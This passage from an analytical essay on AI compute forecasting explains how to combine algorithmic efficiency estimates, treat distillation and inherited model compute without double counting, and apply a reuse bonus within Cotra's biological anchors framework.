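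Cursor nevertheless saw no obvious plateau when it continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining. Each doubling of new training reduced the error on Cursor's own code by about the same proportion. Cursor had no fresh model for comparison, so this result is compatible with almost any α.

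## Combining efficiency gains without counting any twice

A forecaster who knows the reuse efficiency can work out how much old training still counts. To convert physical compute into effective compute, the forecaster also needs the efficiency multiplier S(t), which is usually the product of several gains, such as a better architecture, cleaner data and a new kind of post-training. The product is too large if two of the gains overlap, or if one of them comes from an older model's compute that the forecast already includes.

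### How researchers measure a multiplier

To calculate a compute multiplier, a researcher chooses a level of performance, finds how much compute the old and new methods each need to reach it, and divides the old figure by the new one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the multiplier as a function of compute, f(C), so the gain can differ between small and large runs. Training with the new method on C/f(C) compute gives the same performance as training with the old method on C.

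Their experiments followed the usual procedure of replacing one modern component at a time with an older one, here in a language model with 3.6 million parameters, and comparing how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. The AdamW optimiser reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with an older optimiser, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

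Suppose two methods each have an efficiency multiplier of 2. If researchers measured the second with the first already in place, the combined multiplier is 4, because compute fell from 8 units to 4 and then from 4 to 2. If they measured each method alone against the same 8-unit baseline, the combined multiplier is 4 only if the second method still halves compute when added to the first. Both measurements also have to come from the same scale, because the gain may change with the size of the run.

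Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to test whether their gains multiply. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined gain of 3.55×, but the measured gain was 1.33×. For the whole move from an LSTM, the type of network that language models used before the Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than a Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test exaggerates what the modern engine contributes. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because when they compared individual training runs instead of lines fitted through many model sizes, the four components together were worth 2.7×, much closer to the prediction.

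### What the published estimates cover

Researchers can rarely run such experiments on large models, so most estimates come from models that developers have already released. One approach is to choose a score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Another is to fit a statistical model that links performance, compute and release date.

Anson Ho collected the main estimates in a 2026 review for Epoch AI. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) covers pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses scores from 38 benchmarks, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker made another statistical estimate the same year. Aaron Scher drew trend lines through models released between 2023 and 2025. For post-training, Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated the gains from individual methods, and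 Ho and Berg (2025) estimated the gains of the first reasoning models.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3× a year (1.5–64×) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3× a year (2–40×) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6× a year (1–50×) |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | median 16× a year; own guess 20× (2–200×) |
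| Davidson and colleagues, 2023 | Single post-training methods | usually 5–30× each |
| Ho and Berg, 2025 | Reasoning training | about 10×, once |
| Ho's overall guess, 2026 | All training | 10× a year (2–50×) |

Some rows are yearly rates and others are one-time gains. A threefold yearly gain over two years, multiplied by a tenfold gain from reasoning training, gives a 90-fold gain, or about 9.5× a year. Over four years, the same two sources give an 810-fold gain, or only 5.3× a year, because developers can introduce reasoning training only once.

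The rows also overlap. The estimates marked "mostly pretraining" use the scores of finished models, so they include some of the gain from post-training, although public compute figures seldom include the compute used for it. Multiplying Scher's 16× by another 10× for reasoning would therefore count part of the reasoning gain twice. Ho's overall guess already includes post-training, so a forecaster who uses it should not add a separate gain for reasoning models.

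The ranges are wide because data points are few and short gaps between releases can produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 244 million-fold (5¹²) in a year. Ho sets such cases aside as dubious but still thinks several-fold yearly progress is likely, partly because different approaches give similar estimates. In one check, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about the same training compute. That implies a gain of 2–5× a year.

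Ho also tested the 10× figure against history. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year would mean a millionfold improvement in efficiency between two models whose designs are not very different. Ho suspects that much of the measured gain comes from better data and some from larger runs.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and measured how far each model's error was above the lowest error they thought possible. The gap shrank in proportion to compute^(−0.067) for LSTMs and compute^(−0.093) for Transformers. Because the exponents differ, no single number describes the Transformer's advantage. The advantage grows in proportion to

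compute^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = compute^0.39

where compute is the amount used to train the Transformer. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore raises the multiplier about 2.4-fold. The measured gain was 7.9× at a fairly high error and 29× at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. Extending the lines gives about 77× for the compute levels of 2017.

A forecaster can easily count this growth in compute twice. Suppose developers invent nothing new next year but train a Transformer on ten times as much compute. Efficiency measured against an LSTM has improved 2.4-fold, so effective compute appears to have grown 24-fold, but measured against this year's Transformer, it has grown tenfold. If the requirement is stated in terms of this year's Transformers, tenfold is correct. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts Transformers trained on more compute every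 year. The models' efficiency grows about 63% a year compared with LSTMs but stays at 2× compared with ordinary Transformers.

Their reconstruction of progress from 2012 to 2023 comes to 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. (The 20,000× in Ho's review comes from an earlier version of their work.) On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total comes from two changes whose value depends on the size of the training run. One is the move to Transformers. The other is a correction in how developers divide compute between model size and training data, which was worth 3.7× at 2023 scale. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had favoured model size too much, and the mistake mattered more as runs grew.

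These totals depend on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the reconstruction extends the results to runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller, and the lines still agree with the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485× to about 36,000×. The experiments also left out improvements in data and post-training. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale dependence as only weak evidence against projecting future algorithmic progress from the past. But the choice of baseline matters whatever the exact exponents are. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed scale independence because they had too little data to test it.

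### When better methods go with larger or smaller runs

Ho's 2024 model assumed that all developers had equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers differ, and that they choose the size of a training run after seeing how good their methods are. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fitted model attributes some of the improvement from methods to data and underestimates yearly progress. The model overestimates progress if those developers use less data because their methods are good.

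Whitfill's evidence suggests that Ho's 2024 model overestimates the rate of progress. In controlled experiments, prediction error falls with the amount of data at an exponent of about 0.37, whereas the exponent in Ho's model was about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Correcting a threefold yearly gain for this would leave a gain of about 13% a year.

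Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the two exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the size of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year looked like 16.5% when the correlation between data and methods was 0.5, and like 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill's other estimate, with Snodin and Becker, is 3× a year, so the correction should widen a forecaster's range without replacing the central figure.

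Ho and colleagues reduced the problem in 2025 by comparing models within a family, where the developer had used the same methods and data throughout. Their equation is

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the value of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, then calculated how fast b rose among the most capable models. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the yearly multiplier is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The estimate of k comes from only twelve models. Using the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20× a year, and using Llama 2 alone gives 4×.

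Leaving out inherited compute biases the same equation. If earlier training counts in full, the toy developer who added 1 unit to a 3-unit base used 4 units. A researcher who records only 1 unit will estimate b too high by 0.168 × ln 4, or 0.23, which is about nine months of normal progress. This credits the developer with a fourfold gain in compute efficiency that never happened. If reuse becomes more common over time, the error also makes the trend too steep.

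### What post-training is worth on a particular base

In Epoch AI's illustration of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, a model with 20 million dollars of pretraining matches one with 200 million once its 2 million dollars of post-training uses reasoning methods. The apparent efficiency multiplier depends on what the researcher counts.

| What the forecaster compares | Calculation | Apparent multiplier |
|---|---|---|
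| Pretraining alone | 200 ÷ 20 | 10 |
| All training on both sides | 202 ÷ 22 | 9.2 |
| All training of the old model against own-run compute of a new model on an existing base | 202 ÷ 2 | 101 |

The 101 in the last row is the real gain of 9.2 multiplied by 11, the ratio of lineage compute to own-run compute when a developer reuses the 20 million dollar base. A forecaster who uses 101 as the multiplier and then adds the inherited compute to the supply counts the base twice.

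The tenfold gain may not hold on a larger base model, so 200 million dollars of pretraining with the new post-training may not perform like 2 billion dollars under the old recipe. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI couldn't readily have tested this in time, because post-training larger models takes more experiments and compute. Ho suspects that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Epoch AI also says that the tenfold figure rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

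Part of the gain was possible because developers had been using little compute for post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models had used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI argues that tripling post-training compute then became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In its example, tripling post-training from 2 million dollars costs another 4 million, while tripling the smaller pretraining run costs another 40 million. This advantage ends as post-training catches up. If post-training compute grows tenfold every four months, its cost rises from 2 million dollars to 20 million after four months and 200 million after eight, when it takes most of the budget.

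A forecaster should not treat the gains that Davidson and colleagues found as a yearly rate. Two methods that give gains of 5× and 30× on their own would give 150× together only if they improved the model in unrelated ways, and two methods that both help a model reason for longer probably overlap. Some of the benefit also comes from computation after training. Gundlach and colleagues note that the tenfold gain from reasoning makes the model substantially more expensive to use.

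### Whether reinforcement learning compute trades one for one

Adding reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute assumes that a unit of either improves a model equally. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that reinforcement learning needs much more compute for each further gain as it grows. He estimates from OpenAI's published charts for its reasoning models that developers need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from letting the model use 100 times as much compute when it answers. In the charts for o1, using 100 times as much compute to answer raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

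Ord then uses estimates that 100 times more pretraining improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more compute for answering. Together, these figures imply that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take about a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, so each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning gives about a third of the gain from a tenfold increase in pretraining.

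The figures are compatible with Epoch AI's illustration of gains that need little compute, because a tenfold increase adds little compute when the starting amount is small. If gains follow this logarithmic pattern, the next unit of compute yields a larger gain in reinforcement learning than in pretraining until reinforcement learning has used a third as much compute as pretraining. After that, pretraining yields more. For Composer 2.5, that point would come when about 10 of its 40 units of lineage compute (each 10²⁴ FLOP) had gone to reinforcement learning. Cursor has not said how it divided its 34 units between reinforcement learning and continued pretraining.

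Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes how firmly the charts support Ord's ratio, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis and there are few data points. In a separate experiment at much smaller scale, a better reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Methods have probably also improved since o1 and o3, partly through better and more varied training tasks. Epoch AI also notes that reinforcement learning can teach models to do tasks that no amount of extra thinking had made possible, and a comparison based on a single mathematics test misses that benefit.

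The definition of the from-scratch equivalent requires comparing models that use the same mix of training, and forecasters who do this can avoid choosing an exchange rate. They do need one when the requirement comes from a pretraining trend and the supply contains a large amount of reinforcement learning. They should then convert the reinforcement learning into pretraining equivalents before applying S(t), and check that S(t) doesn't already include the gain from reasoning.

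### Better data, and gains that belong to hardware

Most yearly estimates of software progress are residuals, the gains left after researchers subtract the effect of compute, so they include better data as well as better algorithms. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that this makes the usual name, "algorithmic progress", misleading. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared training recipes from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2 and datasets from OpenWebText (2019) to UltraFineWeb (2025). They warn that it would be naive to conclude from their results that most progress between 2019 and 2024 came from data engineering and that work on models mattered much less.

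The contribution of better data is unsettled. Gundlach and colleagues put it at no more than about 3×, based on a study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. The researchers who ran that study reported a 10× gain for their own new dataset. Whatever the true share, a forecaster who starts with a residual of 3× a year and multiplies it by a separate data gain would count data twice.

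Steven Byrnes gives a finer breakdown in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and the correction to how it was scaled, add up to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. The main items are mixture-of-experts models at 2–3×, several smaller changes at under 1.5× in total, and another 2× for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues left out. Byrnes adds that methods that let models read long texts may be very important but are hard to express as an efficiency gain.

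On this account, the rest of the apparent progress comes partly from data and partly from engineering that forecasters may already have counted as hardware. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their peak speed, then buys many more, and communication between them lowers the figure to 40%. If its engineers restore 60%, they might call this a 1.5× efficiency gain, but a forecaster who multiplies the number of chips by a constant 60% has already included it. Similarly, new chips may perform cheaper, less precise arithmetic, and engineers may need to adapt the training method to use it. If this lowers costs 1.3-fold, any trend in FLOP per dollar already includes the saving.

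Byrnes suspects that this kind of double counting explains part of Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate that efficiency improves about 4× a year. Byrnes has no experience training language models and offers the explanation tentatively. The argument about what to count applies whether or not double counting explains Amodei's figure.

Byrnes uses nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, as a check. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost 73 dollars to train, against about 43,000 dollars for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests splitting the roughly 600-fold saving like this:

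| Source of the saving | Factor | Where a FLOP-based forecast counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | Physical compute |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 | Physical compute |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | Efficiency multiplier |
| Better data | 8 | Efficiency multiplier |

The factors are guesses, chosen to show that the account is plausible. If they are right, the efficiency multiplier is 40, or about 1.7× a year. Treating the whole factor of 600 as software would give about 2.5× a year and count the hardware gains twice, because C(t) already includes them.

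### Distillation and the missing teacher

If training BERT took 100 units of compute, training its student DistilBERT took 3. A researcher who records only DistilBERT's compute will find a 33-fold gain in efficiency. Including BERT's compute raises the total to 103 units for slightly worse performance than BERT's, so the gain disappears.

A developer can use the same teacher many times. If ten students share BERT, each one's share of the teacher is 10 units. Adding the student's own 3 units gives 13, nearly eight times less than BERT's 100. This helps someone who wants ten small models, but a forecaster of transformative AI needs to know what the largest training runs can achieve, and the 33× doesn't apply to those. Suppose the next run uses 400 units. No teacher exists at that level to distil from. The old teacher can help with the early part of the run, adding at most about 97 units, the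 reduction in compute from distilling DistilBERT. That makes the run equivalent to at most about 1.24 times its own compute, whereas putting 33 into S(t) would count it as 13,200 units.

A forecaster can easily credit a teacher model twice, once as inherited compute and again as an efficiency gain. For example, they might correctly give DistilBERT 3 units of its own compute and 97 units of inherited compute, then apply the 33× multiplier from a published efficiency trend to the total. This would give 3,300 units to a model that performs slightly worse than a 100-unit model.

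Ho makes the same point about effective compute in the review for Epoch AI. If developers have only trained models with up to 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets them reach existing capabilities with less compute but doesn't give them higher capabilities at 10²⁵ FLOP. Exceptions can arise when a company keeps its largest model private. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. If a teacher has never been released, its student can look like a new frontier model trained on surprisingly little compute. Developers can also train a student on only its teacher's best outputs, which might make it better than the teacher usually is.

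Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because they wanted to know how capability depends on the compute in the final training run. Scher objects that future developers will use existing models to train new ones, so excluding distilled models makes the measured rate of catching up less realistic. Each choice suits its author's question. Nobody outside the AI companies knows which models are distilled, but some studies that tried to remove them still found very fast progress, so distillation probably does not explain all of it.

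### Catching up and moving the frontier

Catch-up progress reduces the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Frontier progress improves on every earlier model at a given amount of compute. Catch-up can be faster because later developers know that the goal is possible, may know which methods worked, and can train on outputs from the models they are trying to match.

Scher measured catch-up using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, Scher found the models that had reached that score with the least compute so far and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 57-fold a year on a weighted average. As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the compute,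 and did better on most tests when allowed to reason.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, first objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were the main cause of the results. Their developers are widely thought to have used extra compute to make up for less efficient methods, so later models could match them with less compute. Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The average fell from 57× to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×, and Shah accepted that they weren't the main cause.

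Shah's other objections are harder to answer. The rates for individual scores in Scher's analyses ranged from 1.15× to more than 19,000× a year, and they became far larger when Scher included Grok 4. This spread suggests the method is sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. Later models are also more likely to have trained on material resembling the tests, and more likely to use long reasoning, which replaces some training compute with compute used when the model runs. Shah still considers 3× a year too low for catch-up. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall 20-fold in a year, and Shah predicted about 13-fold.

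Byrnes thinks distillation is also the main reason the cost of running a model at a given quality has been falling by about 3× a year. As the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them reach quality levels that once required a large model. Epoch AI estimates that the cost is falling faster, by roughly 5–10× a year, and also gives distillation as one cause. It warns that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so the measured fall may overstate how quickly cheap models match expensive ones in ordinary use.

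The relevant rate for a forecast of transformative AI is the frontier rate, because no earlier model will have reached the required level. Ho and colleagues' 6× a year is closer to this than Scher's 16×, since it follows the most capable models at each date. When they instead followed the models with the best methods, whatever their size, they found 9× a year. That is probably too high for a supply curve, because multiplying the largest developer's compute by the best methods anywhere assumes that one company has both.

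### Building one multiplier

A forecaster can build S(t) in the following order.

1. Choose a reference year and a reference method, and express the requirement in the same terms. If R is in FLOP for a 2026 Transformer, gains over an LSTM do not belong in S(t).
2. For each gain, write down the stage of training it covers, the scale at which researchers measured it, and whether it is a yearly rate or a single improvement.
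3. Remove any gain that another estimate already includes. An estimate based on finished models' scores usually includes some post-training, and a residual usually includes data.
4. Put cheaper chips and better use of chips in C(t), not in S(t).
5. Replace catch-up rates with frontier rates.
6. Check how each estimate treats models that inherited compute. If it recorded them at own-run compute, raise their compute before measuring the trend, or use a trend that leaves them out.
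7. Count a teacher either as inherited compute or as part of the multiplier.
8. Check which methods the estimate of α assumes. If it compares the reused model with a newcomer using today's methods, S(t) applies to the whole of N + αB. If the newcomer uses the methods of the base model's time, the old compute takes the multiplier of that time.
9. Multiply the remaining gains for the high estimate. For the low estimate, assume that they overlap completely and keep only the largest.

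For example, suppose the reference year is two years before the forecast run. Pretraining has improved 3× a year, or ninefold in total, and developers have since introduced reasoning training worth 10×. S is 90 if the gains are independent and 10 if they overlap completely, so the yearly rate is between about 3.2× and 9.5×. Ho's overall guess of 10× a year would give 100. That guess already includes post-training, so the forecaster should use it in place of the 90 and not multiply the two.

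## Entering inherited compute in biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), one of the most influential compute forecasts, uses the human brain and its evolution to estimate how much compute transformative AI would need with 2020's methods. The reference year for its efficiency multiplier is therefore 2020. The forecast has no term for compute inherited from an earlier AI model, so a forecaster who wants to add one has to work out what the compute requirement already covers.

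### How Cotra's model works

In Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. The forecast uses a narrower proxy, the date when someone can afford to train a single model that would have this effect if copies of it were at work everywhere.

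Cotra first estimates the size of that model. The human brain does roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, assuming each synapse does about one operation each time it fires. Cotra's middle estimate for the model is ten times higher, at 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time the model needs to process as much as a person takes in during one second. Existing networks have a fairly steady ratio of computation to parameters, and at that ratio the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

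The next step is to estimate the training, for which Cotra uses the formula

training compute = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^0.8 is the number of data points the model needs. H is the effective horizon, or how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second. A ten-minute game that gives feedback only at the end could have a horizon of ten minutes.

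Cotra, for example, estimates the cost of training a small model to learn new video games as quickly as a person does. The horizon is an hour (3,600 seconds), F is 10¹¹, P is 3 billion and K is 1,700. Multiplying these gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost 200 million dollars in 2020. For a transformative model, Cotra puts a probability distribution on each input instead of a single value.

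Four of the six anchors use the formula. The lifetime and evolution anchors skip it and take a total directly from biology.

| Anchor | What sets the figure | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Model above, feedback after about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Same computation per second, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
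| Medium-horizon network | Model above, feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Model above, feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

Cotra then projects three trends. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would reach 1 billion dollars in 2025 and then double every two years. Better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years. Epoch AI's summary adds that each trend has a ceiling, such as 1% of the largest economy's GDP for spending. If the compute required halves every 2.5 years,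 the three trends together increase effective compute about 2.5-fold a year. Cotra's median date was 2052.

Cotra accounts for better methods by lowering the compute requirement, whereas the formula E(t) = C(t) × S(t) accounts for them by raising the supply. The two approaches are equivalent, as Open Philanthropy notes in describing Tom Davidson's successor model, which counts software progress on the supply side.

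Secondary accounts of the model differ on some of its figures. Alexander's review gives the three network anchors as 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶ FLOP, while Epoch AI gives 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ and swaps the weights of the short and long horizons. Alexander's figure for the long-horizon anchor is a hundred times lower than Cotra's. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that difference would move the anchor's date by about five years. Anyone adjusting the model for something as small as reuse should therefore start from the report's own numbers.

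### What the requirement covers

The compute requirement is for training one model from scratch. Cotra defines it as the compute researchers would need with 2020 methods, after spending two to five years designing the run. The matching spending forecast covers the final training run and excludes experiments and salaries.

The same total includes fine-tuning. Cotra describes how a company might automate customer service calls by training a general language model on internet text, fine-tuning it on call transcripts, and improving it with reinforcement learning based on people's ratings. Cotra treats this whole sequence as one training problem and guesses that learning to write sensible English would be a large part of the work. A company that downloaded the general model would skip that part, but the compute requirement would still include it.

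The biological anchors report accounts for transfer between skills through the horizon length. Cotra describes three views of how short-horizon training, such as predicting text, helps with skills that play out over months.

- Predicting what comes next teaches the model most of what it needs, and it reaches human level on other skills with very little fine-tuning. The overall horizon is then short.
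- Some share of the training data, perhaps 1% or 10%, has to consist of long tasks. These tasks dominate the cost because each one takes so long.
- Each longer timescale needs less data than the one before. If 80% of the data goes to the shortest tasks, 80% of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on, the average horizon is about 15 minutes. If the share is 20%, the average is 4.4 years.

Cotra began the project leaning towards the view that long tasks dominate and finished it very uncertain. The choice of view can move the requirement from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. But all three views concern transfer within the training of one model, and none of them subtracts training that someone else has already done. The requirement is therefore the compute needed to train the model from scratch.

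### What a newborn has already inherited

The anchors also differ in whether they count what the brain inherits from evolution. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and gets 10²⁴ FLOP. This is the computation one person does while growing up, and it leaves out everything evolution did to produce a brain that learns so well. Cotra told Filan that the lifetime anchor assumes researchers can somehow write down the baby's learning algorithm. The evolution anchor assumes that they have to repeat the search that found the algorithm, "in addition to the baby's learning and development work".

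Cotra estimates the compute of that search by multiplying three rough numbers: 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, 10²¹ animals alive at any moment, and 10⁴ FLOP per second for each animal, about what a nematode's nervous system does. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

In the notation N + αB, N is the compute of a human lifetime and B is the compute of evolution. B is 10¹⁷ times larger than N, so evolution contributes more than the lifetime whenever α is above 10⁻¹⁷. The medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would correspond to an α of about 3 in 10 million. Cotra did not derive the anchor this way, but the comparison shows that the lifetime anchor would be far too low even if only a tiny fraction of evolution's compute were useful.

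In AI terms, evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP is closer to total research compute, including abandoned runs, than to lineage compute, the compute behind a set of inherited weights. Animals pass on genes, not trained brains, and most of the animals in Cotra's total left no descendants. Even if every animal in a single line of ancestors had a human brain, the line, counted one animal at a time, would have used 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10¹⁶ seconds, or 10³¹ FLOP. At least ten of the anchor's 41 orders of magnitude therefore come from population size.

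Cotra partly accounts for inheritance in the lifetime anchor. Babies may have "baked-in priors" about faces, language and physical objects, and researchers might need extra compute to build these into a model or to let it catch up without them. Existing models also need far more experience than people do. GPT-3 trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, and DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Partly for these reasons, Cotra raises the anchor a thousandfold to 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra then reduces the probability of amounts that companies could already afford, since they would presumably have built transformative AI if those amounts were enough, and this raises the median to 10²⁸.

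The main argument for the lifetime anchor is that children learn this quickly. Some people told Cotra that a model with a good enough curriculum might do the same, or might eventually develop its own, more efficient way of learning. Cotra was not persuaded, because models had consistently taken longer than people to learn the same task. The simplest objection, which Alexander gives in Astral Codex Ten, is that humans aren't blank slates, so our training data includes what our ancestors experienced. He would still give the lifetime anchor more weight than Cotra does.

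The evolution anchor has the advantage of describing a process that did produce human intelligence, without requiring anyone to understand it. Cotra thinks it probably overstates the compute developers need, because ecology set the population sizes, which were probably far larger than an efficient search would use, and survival was a noisy test of intelligence. On Cotra's estimate, AlphaStar's entire training took less compute than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do much more than the tiny jellyfish-like animals that first had neurons.

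Other critics think 10⁴¹ FLOP is too low. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects their arguments. Cotra counts only animals' brains, but evolution also needed a world for them to live in. Nuño Sempere estimated that simulating that world would take from 5 × 10²⁷ to at least 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, too little to change the total. Ege Erdil got 10⁴⁵ by converting all the energy Earth received from the Sun into computation at the theoretical limit of efficiency, and a simulation of every molecule would take about 10⁶⁰. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Erdil's theoretical limit with the efficiency of the human brain or body and got 2 × 10⁴⁰ to 6 × 10⁴⁰, slightly below Cotra's figure. Separately, people can only exist where evolution succeeded, so its success on Earth may have been lucky. A rerun might therefore need many attempts, which could add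 up to six orders of magnitude to the estimate.

The genome and network anchors take intermediate positions. The genome anchor assumes that researchers still have to find a good learning algorithm but can search for it much more efficiently than evolution did. The long-horizon network anchor assumes that a model must acquire the ability to learn new skills quickly, which evolution gave to humans. Evolution selected animals over whole generations, so Cotra uses horizons of months or years for this ability. The short-horizon network anchor assumes that developers can avoid most of the training this requires.

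### Bounds and central estimates

The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach, arguing that the brain and a future AI system may use computation so differently that we can learn little about one from the compute behind the other. According to Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Yudkowsky also expected someone to discover a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. Such a discovery would not fit into a smooth trend in algorithmic progress.

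Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, had already argued that the method is useful even if the first transformative system works in some other way. *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* makes this argument, and Karnofsky repeated it in reply to Yudkowsky. By the time developers can afford to train a brain-sized model by brute force, they will probably have found a way to build transformative AI, either by that route or a cheaper one, so the forecast is a soft upper limit on when it arrives.

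Yudkowsky answered that the limit holds only if the brute-force route works at all, and he suspected that models like GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond that level. That suspicion was wrong. Alexander notes that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no new approach has replaced deep learning. Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra's median has held up much better.

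The effect of ignoring reuse depends on whether a forecaster treats the median as an upper limit or a central estimate. Karnofsky's argument for an upper limit allows for routes that need less compute, and reusing a model is one of them. Ignoring reuse therefore makes the limit looser than necessary but still valid. Cotra, however, treated the median as a rough central estimate, and ignoring reuse biases a central estimate towards later dates.

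### Adding the reuse bonus once

A forecaster can correct this by either multiplying the supply by the reuse bonus from Barnett's formula or subtracting the usable inherited compute from the requirement, but doing both counts the old model twice.

The medium-horizon anchor, to which Cotra gave the most weight, makes a good example. The calculation below ignores the ceilings on the trends.

1. A dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and four times as much in 2025. A billion dollars then buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
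2. Methods are also four times as efficient in 2025 as in 2020, so the supply is 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms.
3. The requirement is 3 × 10³⁴, about 19 million times the supply. At 2.46-fold growth a year, closing the gap takes 18.6 years, and the forecast date is 2043.
4. Suppose each year's largest model starts from the last one, with α at 1. The reuse bonus approaches 2.46 ÷ (2.46 − 1), or 1.68.
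5. Multiplying the supply by 1.68 brings the date forward by 0.58 of a year, or about seven months.

Subtracting inherited compute from the requirement gives the same date as adding it to the supply. When the supply including the bonus reaches 3 × 10³⁴, about 1.8 × 10³⁴ of it comes from the latest run and 1.2 × 10³⁴ is inherited. The latest run alone therefore meets a requirement of 1.8 × 10³⁴ on that same date.

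| Treatment of inherited compute | Years from 2025 to the requirement |
|---|---|
| Left out | 18.6 |
| Bonus added to supply, α = 0.5 | 18.3 |
| Bonus added to supply, α = 1 | 18.0 |
| Subtracted from requirement, α = 1 | 18.0 |
| Both, α = 1 (double counting) | 17.4 |

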